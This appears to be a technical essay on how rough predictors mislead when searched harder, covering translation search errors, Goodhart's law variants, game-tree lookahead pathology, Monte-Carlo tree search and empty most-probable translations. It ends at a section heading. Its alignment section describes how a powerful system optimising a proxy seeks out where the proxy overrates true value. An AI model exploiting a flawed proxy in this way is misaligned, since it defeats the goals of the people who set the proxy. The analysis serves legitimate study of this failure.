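# How heuristic predictors fail when search power grows

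## What goes wrong when a rough predictor is searched too hard

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested an English-to-German translation model that worked well with the usual partial search. They replaced that search with an exact one, which is guaranteed to find the output with the highest probability under the model. For 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences, that output contained no words.

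The translation model in this example is a predictor, a function that estimates something a system cannot check directly. People write some predictors by hand, such as a formula that counts pieces to estimate who is winning a board game, and train others from data, such as a network that estimates whether an answer is right. A candidate's score is the number the predictor gives it. Its true quality is how well it meets the actual goal, such as a faithful translation or a winning position. Search means generating or examining candidates and keeping those with the best scores, and the search budget is how much of this a system does.

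Some tasks have an exact checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs. On these tasks an answer passes only if it is correct, so extra search can waste time but can't mislead. Predictors are used for the many tasks that have no exact checker.

Engineers usually test a predictor on ordinary candidates and find that it is roughly right. But a search returns the candidate with the highest score among all those it examined, and a predictor that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about that one.

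### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the search misses the candidate that the predictor scores highest. A model error occurs when the predictor scores a worse candidate above a better one. Machine translation researchers have worked with this distinction for more than twenty years, and Germann, Jahr and colleagues (2004), in *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation*, set out how the two interact. They compared the translation that a program returned with the highest-scoring translation available. A human evaluator judged whether each was perfect, meaning flawless English that kept the full meaning of the source. That gives six outcomes:

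| Outcome | Did the search return the top-scoring translation? | Is the top-scoring translation perfect? | Is the returned translation perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | yes | yes | yes |
| Pure model error | yes | no | no |
| Deadly search error | no | yes | no |
| Fortuitous search error | no | no | yes |
| Harmless search error | no | yes | yes |
| Compound error | no | no | no |

A perfect search would turn every deadly search error into a correct translation. It would also turn every fortuitous search error into a pure model error, replacing a good translation with a bad one. Harmless errors would stay harmless. On this yes-or-no scoring, more search helps if deadly errors outnumber fortuitous ones and hurts if there are fewer of them. The scoring doesn't capture the effect on compound errors, where a perfect search replaces one imperfect translation with another that may be far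 worse.

A little notation takes care of degrees. Let $G$ be true quality, $s^*$ the truly best candidate, $\hat{s}$ the candidate with the highest score, and $s'$ the candidate that the search returned. Then the total loss is

$$G(s^*) - G(s') = [G(s^*) - G(\hat{s})] + [G(\hat{s}) - G(s')]$$

The bracket $G(s^*) - G(\hat{s})$ is the loss from model error under a perfect search. It is never negative, and more searching doesn't change it. The bracket $G(\hat{s}) - G(s')$ is the loss from search error, and it can have either sign. It is negative when the search misses the top-scoring candidate but happens to find one with a higher $G$. A complete search brings this bracket to zero, which eliminates any such gain.

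Search errors can hide model errors. The candidates that a predictor overrates most may be rare, or they may lie off the path that a limited search takes. A weak search then never reaches them, the outputs look fine, and people conclude that the predictor is fine too. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) calls it "lucky bias" when a narrow search covers up some of a translation model's errors. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, compares curing a model error with search errors to "fighting fire with fire". Relying on search errors in this way also means that engineers have to retune the search budget for each training technique, network design and language pair.

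Telling the two errors apart is harder than defining them. As Germann and colleagues noted, the only way to prove a search error is to produce a candidate with a higher score. Researchers often compare the system's output with a known good answer, such as a human translation. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) counts a search error if the human text has the higher score and a model error if the machine's output does. This test catches only some search errors because, as *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote, nobody knows the highest possible score for a given input. A system can show almost no search errors on this test and still have missed an absurd candidate with an even higher score. Stahlberg and Byrne could rule that out because their search was exact.

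### Goodhart's law and two of its variants

The problem of selecting on an imperfect measure is well known outside computing. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

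*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. Causal Goodhart involves an intervention that changes the system, and adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, which is all that a search does. In the basic set-up, someone keeps every candidate whose score $M$ is at least a threshold $c$. Raising $c$ corresponds to searching harder.

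In regressional Goodhart the score is the true quality plus random noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

A candidate with a very high score is probably good, but noise has probably raised its score too. Selecting on the score favors both quality and lucky noise, so the winner is worth less than its score, and the gap typically grows with the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed the same effect in business decisions. A firm that picks the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimate, should expect to be disappointed, even when no estimate is biased.

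A choice can disappoint and still be the best one available. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the noise has the same spread everywhere, a higher threshold still brings higher true quality on average, so the top-scoring candidate is the best choice even though its score is an overestimate. Picking the top score can do harm when the predictor is much less certain about some candidates than about others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are off by about $2 (one standard deviation), and five lose $20 each, with estimates that are off by about $100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but picking the highest selects a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest of the five noisier estimates usually exceeds the highest of the other five, which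 is typically about $12.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that starts with a prior expectation of how good options usually are and discounts high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. This works if the prior and the uncertainties are right. If either is seriously flawed, a wide enough search will tend to find options that the flaw makes look better than they are, which is the problem the correction was meant to solve.

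In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and quality holds where people measured it but can fail at extreme scores, which lie outside that range. This can happen without any noise. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes, one of which is a predictor too simple for the full range. Suppose true quality is $x - x^2/40$, and every measured candidate lies between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. The straight line $M = x$ fits those measurements very well, with an error of only 0.1 at $x = 2$. As a search pushes $x$ upward, true quality climbs until it reaches 10 at $x = 20$. Beyond that, the score $M$ keeps rising while true quality falls, to 0 at $x = 40$ and −30 at $x = 60$.

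Beyond $x = 20$, the search enters overoptimisation, the range of search budgets in which the score still rises while true quality falls. The search was still helping at ten times the largest value in the data, so searching beyond the data is risky but can improve true quality well past that limit.

The other cause is a change of regime, where the relation between the predictor and the outcome differs beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when wind speed exceeds its design limit. Someone who uses data from ordinary weather to learn how readings relate to wind damage will have a rule that is correct in those conditions but wrong in a storm, however much of that data they collect.

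### When more search becomes harmful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The term describes how a powerful system that optimises a stand-in for what people value will seek out the places where the stand-in overestimates that value, even if the system has no ill intent. Arbital's entry predicts that this gets worse as the system grows more powerful, because searching a larger space turns up smaller flaws.

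According to the same entry, nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. Mathematicians have since partly worked them out. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes what happens to true quality among the candidates above a threshold as that threshold approaches the highest possible score. In the benign case, the score stops distinguishing among the surviving candidates, but their expected true quality still goes to its maximum. In the weak case, score and quality lose their correlation, and further selection may achieve nothing. In the strong case, expected quality falls, in the limit to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that which case applies depends heavily on how common very large errors are relative to very large true qualities.

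These are statements about the limit, and a real search may stop far short of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses that case with a result called Goldilocks' Law. It considers an agent that maximises a proxy reward containing a limited number of bits of information about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts on no information about the goal. But for any number of bits, however small, some proxy exists that beats this uninformed baseline, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This does not guarantee that the proxy someone actually has is one of the useful ones, or that anyone will notice when the agent becomes too capable for it.

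The size of the search budget is by itself a poor guide to whether a predictor has been searched too hard. In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (Davidmanheim, 2019), Manheim cautioned that a long search doesn't necessarily indicate an extreme result, since it may just mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. Counting the points visited makes sense for a naive grid search but much less for gradient descent, which follows the slope of the score and can reach in a few steps a point that only a very fine grid would hit.

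Manheim suggested looking for warning signs in the result instead. One is a score that is extreme compared with most of the search space, especially if it sits on a tall, narrow peak. Another is an input with extremely large or small values. He gave the example of a rocket that engineers have made extremely light to save money. It performs well in every test but has a structural weakness that only an untested scenario will expose. He offered these signs as ideas, without numerical cut-offs, so researchers can use them to decide where to look but not when to stop searching.

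### Three ways for the output to fail

A search pushed too far can fail in ways that look quite different to the person reading the output. In the mildest failure, the scores no longer carry information about quality, so the choice becomes random. Because each choice can still look reasonable, this failure shows up only in the average over many choices.

Sometimes the output is degenerate, such as an empty text or one phrase repeated many times. This failure is severe but easy to catch, because an empty text is obviously not a translation.

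The most troublesome output is an artefact, a candidate that scores very well only because the predictor is wrong about it. An artefact may look excellent, and exposing it takes an independent measurement of true quality. The predictor was used because that measurement is hard to obtain. Strictly speaking, the empty translation is also an artefact, but it is worth labelling separately because it takes much less vigilance to spot.

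No single accepted name covers all three failures. Translation researchers speak of model errors, decision analysts of the optimizer's curse, and writers on AI alignment of Goodhart effects. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. That definition is probably broad enough to cover all three, but a reader couldn't use it to predict whether the result will be noise, an empty output or a persuasive mistake.

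The word "search" covers a similar variety. A game-playing program can increase its lookahead depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. A translation program can search more completely, up to an exact search that finds the mode, the single most probable output of a probabilistic model. Other systems can consider more candidates. Best-of-n, for example, draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. That score may come from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people or a stronger judge would rate an answer, or from a verifier, which predicts whether an answer or one of its steps is correct. A robot can use a stronger planner, which finds higher-scoring plans against the same predictor of what its actions will do. A language model can reason for longer before it answers, but this fits the definition of search most loosely because often no explicit score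 selects the answer.

Search budgets are measured in units that can't be converted into one another, such as moves of lookahead and sampled answers, so a safe budget for one system gives little guidance about another. A safe budget also depends on the predictor. A better predictor can support a harder search, and a harmless budget can become harmful if the planner improves while the predictor stays the same. The useful measure is therefore relative scale, meaning how strong one component of a system is compared with another that it depends on.

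## Game trees in which deeper lookahead makes moves random

Chess and checkers have too many possible continuations for a program to follow each one to the end of the game. Programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead and use an evaluation function, or evaluator, to predict who is winning in the positions they reach.

Minimax is the standard way to turn those estimates into a move. One player, Max, wants a high value, and the other, Min, wants a low one. A position gets the highest value among the positions one move later if Max is to move, and the lowest if Min is to move. Suppose Max has two moves. After the first, Min can reach positions worth −5 or 2, and after the second, positions worth 3 or 1. Min would pick −5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so Max should choose the second move. A deeper search repeats this calculation over more levels.

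The calculation treats the estimates as exact. Only the evaluator can be wrong, because the program has the true rules of the game, unlike one that plans with a learned model of its environment. Looking further ahead bases each move's score on many more evaluations of positions further away, but doesn't change which moves the program can choose from.

By 1980, experience with chess and checkers programs had convinced almost everyone that deeper search gives better moves. The computer scientists Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently found mathematical models in which deeper search makes moves worse. Researchers call this effect game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology.

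### Nau's theorem

In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau considered games without draws. With perfect play from both sides, every position in such a game is either won or lost for Max. A player in a lost position has no good move, so the choice of move matters only in positions where the player to move is winning. Nau called these critical nodes.

In his tree $G(m,n)$, each critical node has $m$ moves that keep the win and $n$ moves that lose it. Every other position also has $m+n$ moves, all of them losing. A random player therefore chooses correctly at a critical node with probability $m/(m+n)$.

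Nau's evaluator gives each position a whole number from 0 to $r$. It makes errors at the same rate everywhere in the tree, and an error about one position reveals nothing about errors elsewhere. Let $P$ be the list of probabilities with which it gives each number to a won position (lost positions get the mirror image), and let $D_{m,n}(P,d)$ be the chance of a correct move at a critical node after a search to depth $d$. Nau's theorem is that

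$$\lim_{d\to\infty} D_{m,n}(P,d) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

for almost every $P$ and for all but finitely many values of $m$ and $n$. "Almost every" means that an evaluator drawn at random from a continuous distribution would be an exception with probability zero. So as long as the search stops short of the end of the game, looking further and further ahead makes the program no better than a random player.

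As the search deepens, the moves at a critical node become more and more likely to receive the same backed-up value, so the program must pick among them at random.

### A worked example

The theorem is about infinite depth and doesn't show how soon the damage appears. We can get a rough idea by calculating one case of Nau's model, $G(1,1)$, where every position has two moves and a critical node has one right move and one wrong one. Suppose the evaluator returns only "win" or "loss" for Max and is right 90% of the time.

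There are four kinds of position. The letters $s$, $t$, $u$ and $v$ stand for the chance that each kind gets the value "win".

| Chance of the value "win" | Kind of position | Its two moves lead to | At the search limit | One level further up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Won for Max, Max to move | one $t$, one $u$ | 0.9 | $s' = 1-(1-t)(1-u)$ |
| $t$ | Won for Max, Min to move | two $s$ | 0.9 | $t' = s^2$ |
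| $u$ | Lost for Max, Min to move | one $s$, one $v$ | 0.1 | $u' = sv$ |
| $v$ | Lost for Max, Max to move | two $u$ | 0.1 | $v' = 1-(1-u)^2$ |

A position with Max to move looks won for Max if at least one of its two moves appears to lead to a win, while a position with Min to move looks won for Max only if both do.

Now put Max at a critical node. The right move leads to a $t$ position and the wrong one to a $u$ position. Max chooses correctly if the right move looks won and the wrong one looks lost, and half the time if they look the same:

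$$t(1-u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[tu + (1-t)(1-u)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{t-u}{2}$$

At depth 1 this is $0.5 + (0.9-0.1)/2 = 0.90$. One more level gives $s' = 0.91$, $t' = 0.81$, $u' = 0.09$ and $v' = 0.19$, so the chance of a correct move drops to 0.86. Repeating the step gives these figures:

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct move | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
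| Chance that both moves get the same value | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The problem starts in the bottom row of the table of positions, where Max is lost. Both moves are bad, and each has a 10% chance of looking good. Max takes whichever looks better, so the chance that the position looks won rises to 19%. This is the optimizer's curse again, but it now occurs at many points inside the search instead of once at the end.

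A better evaluator only delays the problem. While the error rate is small, it roughly doubles every two levels in this tree. An evaluator that is right 99% of the time gives a correct move 99% of the time at depth 1 but only about 90% of the time at depth 8, the same accuracy the 90% evaluator started with.

### Why the moves end up tied

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, showed that ties take over in a much wider class of games. Suppose that every position has $b$ moves, and let $x$ be the chance that a position at the search limit gets the highest value the evaluator can return. If the values are independent, a level where Max chooses followed by a level above it where Min chooses changes $x$ to

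$$\left(1-(1-x)^b\right)^b$$

Repeating this pushes $x$ towards 1 if it starts above a threshold $w(b)$, and towards 0 if it starts below. The threshold is the solution of $(1-x)^b = x$, which is about 0.382 with two moves per position. If $x$ starts at 0.45, the chance rises to 0.54 after four levels, 0.74 after eight and 0.97 after twelve. By then nearly every position gets the top value, regardless of its true value.

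Nau's theorem doesn't require the values to be fully independent. Other positions at the same depth can affect the chance of a top value, provided they can't reduce it by more than a factor $p$. If $c$ is the smallest chance of a top value in the tree and $c/p$ exceeds $w(b)$, the probability that all moves tie goes to 1 as the search deepens. The threshold $w(b)$ is about 0.165 for ten moves and falls towards zero as the number of moves grows, so any evaluator that meets these conditions becomes pathological in a game with enough moves per position.

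### A playable game with the same problem

$G(m,n)$ is an artificial tree, and assuming that the evaluator is no better near the end of the game than at the start is unfavorable to lookahead. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) uses a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented to study the efficiency of search. The players start with a board on which every square holds a random 1 or 0. They take turns cutting the remaining board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and throwing one half away. The player who moves last wins if the final square is a 1, and otherwise the opponent wins. The obvious evaluator counts the remaining 1s.

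This evaluator becomes more accurate as the game goes on. Someone who looks one move ahead and compares the counts finds the right move 59% of the time with 15 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. A deeper search therefore uses much better estimates, but in long games it still led to worse choices.

Nau then changed how the board was filled. In his incremental games, each move in the game tree carries a random +1 or −1, and a square becomes a 1 if the total along the path leading to it is positive. The rules and the evaluator stay the same, but positions that are close together in the tree now have similar prospects. With 13 moves left and two options at each turn, the chance of a correct move compares as follows in Nau's 1983 paper:

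| Lookahead depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 58.1% | 96.5% |
| 9 | 57.0% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for Pearl's game are exact calculations, and those for the incremental game come from 3,200 simulated games. At depth 12 the search reaches positions one move from the end, where the count of 1s determines the winner, and the pathology disappears abruptly. Tests of Pearl's game at only depths 1 to 11 would give no warning of this change.

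The effect of deeper search also depends on the number of moves per position. With seven moves left in Pearl's game, going from depth 1 to depth 5 raised the share of correct moves from 76% to 81% when each position had two moves, but lowered it from 59% to 54% when each had five. In the incremental game with five moves per position, the share rose from 97% to almost 100%.

### Why chess programs gain from depth

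In his 1980 paper, Nau suspected that most games have an underlying pathological tendency, which other factors usually override. His comparison of the two board games suggests one such factor. A chess move changes little on the board, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. Good and bad positions therefore cluster in separate regions of the tree, and a few scattered errors are less likely to make a good region look like a bad one.

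Another suggestion was that evaluators become more accurate towards the end of a game. Nau found little support for this. Chess evaluators had a reputation for being especially poor in the endgame, and the experts on game-playing programs he consulted disagreed with the idea. According to Pearl's own analysis, which Nau summarised in 1983, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra level of depth to avoid pathology in a certain class of games.

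Pearl preferred an explanation based on traps, which are moves that end the game abruptly. A search that reaches checkmate gets an exact value there without using an evaluator. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* describes the supporting analytical result that pathology disappears if each position in a pathological tree ends the game with a probability above a certain threshold. According to *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009), Pearl accepted that similarity between neighbouring positions removes pathology but argued that neighbouring positions in real games aren't similar enough.

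*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) explains how a game tree can avoid pathology without the similar neighbours Nau described or early endings. Luštrek started from Beal's model, in which every position is a win or a loss and the evaluator mistakes one for the other at the same rate at every depth. He replaced the wins and losses with real numbers and the mistakes with random noise of constant size, and the pathology disappeared. Each move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so positions just after an undecided one are also close to undecided, while those many moves later can be clearly won or lost. The same noise seldom makes a clearly lost position look won, so the evaluator confuses wins and losses less often at greater depth.

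Luštrek also explained why minimax normally reduces error. When Max has a better and a worse move, the position's true value is that of the better move. If the evaluator underrates the better move, a higher estimate for the worse move can make up part of the shortfall. The estimate for the worse move can also push the position's value too high, but this is less likely because that move's true value is lower. This effect repeats at each level, so the values that reach the top are closer to the true values.

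An evaluator's granularity, the number of distinct values it can return, connects his model with Beal's. Minimax keeps removing extreme values as it works up the tree. If the evaluator has only a few values, only two are left after a few levels, and the search then matches Beal's pathological model. More moves per position speed this up because minimax keeps only one move's value at each position.

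Researchers disagreed for some time about granularity, the number of distinct values a heuristic can return. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) recount in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that early studies found that having more values did not protect against pathology, while later simulations found that it sharply reduced error. The findings may differ partly because the number of values required depends on the game. Wilson and colleagues, citing Luštrek's earlier work, report that this number grows exponentially with the number of moves when sibling positions are independent. Chess programs typically have thousands of possible values, which may well be enough because neighbouring chess positions are so similar.

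An evaluator's errors can also be harmless. In the chess endgame of king and rook against king, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found that deeper search could make the values less accurate but the moves better. Zuckerman and colleagues explain that the evaluator's bias was similar across the positions at the search limit, so it didn't change their order, which is all a program needs to get right when choosing a move.

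Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, varied the main factors together rather than one at a time. Pathology increased with the number of moves per position and decreased with granularity and with similarity between neighbouring positions. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, confirmed these trends in several kinds of synthetic tree and then tested them on actual games. They treated some rival explanations, such as highly reliable values for some positions, as special cases of similarity between neighbours. These three factors can be checked for a particular game, but they don't provide a formula for the depth at which searching it becomes pathological.

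### Pathological positions in real games

The 2010 experiments also found some pathology in real games. Deeper search helped overall in the two chess endgames that Nau and colleagues studied, but it did worse than shallower search in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In the 8-puzzle, a one-player game of sliding numbered tiles into order, the share was 19.7%. A modified version of Kalah, an African game of sowing seeds into pits, was pathological throughout the game when there were enough moves per position. This version had a fixed number of moves per turn, a fixed game length and no extra turns, so the result may not carry over to ordinary play.

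Wilson and colleagues traced these local failures to one kind of position. Suppose that each position has two moves and that the evaluator is wrong with probability $e$, independently each time. Looking one move further ahead changes the chance of misjudging the position as follows:

| Moves available to the player | Chance of error after looking one move ahead | With $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | $e^2$ | 0.01 |
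| One wins, one loses | $e(1-e)$ | 0.09 |
| Both lose | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 0.19 |

Only lost positions make the error grow. Any game that both players have some chance of winning must contain lost positions, so every interesting game probably has pathological parts. Deeper search doesn't increase the error in every lost position, though. If both moves from a lost position lead to positions where the opponent has two winning replies, looking two moves ahead gives an error of $1-(1-e^2)^2$, or about 2% when $e$ is 10%.

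Error-minimising minimax, a proposed remedy, carries an estimate of the error up the tree along with each value. At every position it compares the result of the deeper search with the evaluator's direct judgement and keeps whichever has the smaller expected error. Take a search two moves deep with an evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time. Max's first move leads to a position where both of Min's replies look won for Max. The search result, a win for Max, has an error of 19%, so the program replaces it with the direct evaluation, which agrees but has an error of 10%. After Max's other move, one of Min's replies looks lost for Max and the other looks won. The program keeps the search result, a loss for Max, because its error is only 9%. Max's starting position therefore looks won, which is wrong only if the first judgement is wrong and the second is right. The probability of this is $0.10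 \times 0.91 = 9.1\%$, compared with 17.29% without the substitution.

Zuckerman and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 games of Pearl's type, each 11 moves long, with an evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7 it made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. Its accuracy fell slightly between depths 7 and 9, because the program can't determine with certainty which positions are truly lost and sometimes applies the wrong error formula. The method also beat minimax at modified Kalah at every depth they tried, using 10,000 random starting boards for each depth.

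These contests gave both programs the same search depth, which favours the new method. Ordinary minimax programs use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that can't affect the final choice. Error-minimising minimax needs the error estimates from those branches, so it can't search as deeply in the same computing time. It also assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluator that misjudges one position usually misjudges similar ones. In a game like chess, where deeper search mostly helps, these drawbacks could easily outweigh the benefit.

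Pearl's older remedy drops minimax. The program treats each value as the probability of a forced win and combines the values by the rules for independent events. In Nau's 1983 tests on Pearl's game, with 13 moves left and a lookahead of 11, this raised the share of correct moves from 52.1% to 67.7%. But in actual play, the new method never won more than 54% of games in matches of 3,200 games at each depth, with both players counting 1s. Nau reasoned that a player has to make good moves throughout a game to win, and the two methods were about equally accurate for most of the game.

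Pathology can also occur without an opponent. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study of path-finding that found some degree of it in over 90% of problems. Luštrek tested a path-finding program on maps from commercial computer games and found that pathology was common but mild. Not all of it came from a misleading evaluator. Some arose because the program took as many steps as it had looked ahead before planning again, so a shallower search replanned more often.

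### Monte-Carlo tree search

Many modern game programs, including AlphaGo, the Go program that made the method famous, use Monte-Carlo tree search. It doesn't look equally far in every direction. It adds one position to the tree at a time and spends more effort on moves that look promising. The most widely used version, UCT, picks the next move $a$ to explore from position $s$ by maximising

$$\overline{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(a)}}$$

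Here $\overline{Q}(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, $n(s)$ and $n(a)$ are the number of visits to position $s$ and move $a$, and $c$ is the exploration constant. A larger $c$ sends more of the search to moves with few visits. The program evaluates each new position with random playouts, a hand-written formula or a neural network, and includes the result in the averages above it in the tree. When it reaches its search limit, it plays the move with the best average.

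UCT finds the best move in the limit of infinite search. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022; shorter version at a planning conference in 2024) asked whether more search can make its choices worse before it reaches that limit. They built artificial trees called critical win-loss games. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. At $\gamma = 0$, no move is a mistake. At $\gamma = 1$, every move except one loses the win, which with $b$ moves per position gives Nau's tree $G(1, b-1)$.

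The researchers measured critical rates in chess using the program Stockfish 13. They sampled positions 10 and 36 half-moves into the game, about 20,000 for each of their four charts, and used deep searches to decide who was winning. In about 40% to 50% of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves changed the winner. Later in the game, most positions had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. These figures probably overstate how often a move in chess loses a win, because the method counts a position as won for whichever side Stockfish rates higher, however slightly. A small change in a nearly level game can therefore count as losing a win.

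Their theorem covers games with $\gamma = 1$. UCT with a budget of $N$ positions becomes pathological, even with a perfect evaluator, if

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\log N}}$$

The values being averaged lie between 0 and 1, but the bound requires the constant $c$ to be about 330 for a budget of 100 positions and about 233,000 for a budget of 10,000. With a constant this large, the averaged values have practically no effect on which moves UCT explores, and it fills in the tree level by level.

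The averages then stop distinguishing won positions from lost ones, as in $G(1,1)$. Two moves below a position that Max has won with Max to move, 75% of positions are won for Max. Two moves below one that Max has lost, the figure is 50%. At four moves the shares are 68.8% and 62.5%, and at six they are 67.2% and 65.6%. Both approach two-thirds. Minimax with a perfect evaluator would get the right answer from the first level. The error here comes from using the average to predict who is winning, and it occurs even if every value in the average is accurate.

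The two shares never become exactly equal, so this count alone doesn't make the choice random. The proof relies on the difference becoming too small for UCT to detect. Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments support the conclusion, since accuracy also fell with exact values when exploration was high.

Pathology also appeared at much lower values of $c$ than the theorem requires. The main experiments used 500 games for each combination of settings and budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations, with evaluations drawn from the distribution of Stockfish's scores. At $\gamma = 1$, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator tested. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it almost vanished. Minimax also showed pathology, particularly when $\gamma$ was 0.7 or more. These failures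 occurred even though the evaluators were fine-grained, with many possible values.

This doesn't mean that UCT gets worse with more time in chess, and the paper leaves open whether it happens outside artificial games. The paper's trees have the same critical rate everywhere, whereas chess mixes forgiving and unforgiving positions. UCT showed little or no pathology even on Pearl's game, though memory limits kept those trees small. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against search budget in the domain at hand before giving UCT more time.

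## Translation and language models whose most probable output is empty

Unlike a game program, which chooses among a few legal moves, a translation program can choose any text. A more thorough search therefore reaches candidates that a weaker one would have missed, including the empty text.

A translation model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence $x$ and the tokens it has already written. One special token marks the end of the text. The probability of a whole translation $y$ is the product of these step probabilities. Programs usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

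$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Large language models assign probabilities to their replies in the same way. Training raises the probability of texts that people wrote, so it seems natural to score replies by their probability and search for the mode, the most probable reply.

### Greedy, beam and exact search

No program can check every possible text. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe.

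Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.4, and the text ends after one more token. The best continuation of A has probability 0.4, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy search starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It misses the best text that starts with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

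Beam search keeps several partial texts instead of one. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the $k$ most probable results, where $k$ is the beam size. With $k = 2$ it would keep both A and B and find the better text. It can still discard the beginning of the best text if $k$ other beginnings of the same length are more probable. The empty text is especially easy to lose this way because it consists only of the end marker, which is very improbable as a first token, and it is compared with first tokens whose continuations haven't yet lowered their scores.

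Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search feasible by using the fact that adding a token can only lower a text's log-probability, because every step probability is below 1. Their program first runs beam search to get one complete text and its score. It then works through the possible texts branch by branch and abandons any partial text that scores below the best complete text so far. It tries the end marker first at each point, which often raises the best score early.

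In the example, beam search has found a text with probability 0.36. The exact search can discard every first token except A and B, because the others have a combined probability of only 0.1. It can then discard all continuations of A, since the best of them reaches only 0.20. This way, it proves that 0.36 is the maximum without looking at most of the texts.

The method is still too slow for everyday translation. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found that about half of their translation sentences needed at most 1,000 runs of the network, but some needed 100,000 or more.

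### Results on 2,169 sentences

Stahlberg and Byrne ran all three searches on the same English-to-German model and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human reference translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the reference | Missed the most probable text | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
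| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search missed the mode for 57.7% of sentences. Most of these misses came from the 51.8% of all sentences whose mode was the empty text, which beam search never returned. When the mode was not empty, beam search found it about 88% of the time.

Increasing the beam size to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still failed to find the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences. Translation quality had already begun to fall at smaller beam sizes because the outputs were getting shorter. Translation researchers call this decline the beam search curse. In the 2022 experiments by Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, BLEU peaked at a beam size of 4 and fell sharply at large sizes.

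Other network designs had the same problem. In two older designs, the most probable output was empty for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences. In a larger, highly tuned model, which scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search, it was empty for 25.8%. That is half the rate of the smaller model, but exact search would still return an empty translation for more than a quarter of sentences.

Empty modes were most common for long source sentences, and almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens had one. A rough calculation shows why length matters. Suppose each token of a good translation, including its end marker, has a probability of 0.6. A text of 10 tokens then has a probability of about 0.6%, and one of 20 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives the empty text a probability of 1 in 10,000, the good translation is more probable than the empty text at 10 tokens but less probable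 at 20.

### Controlling the length

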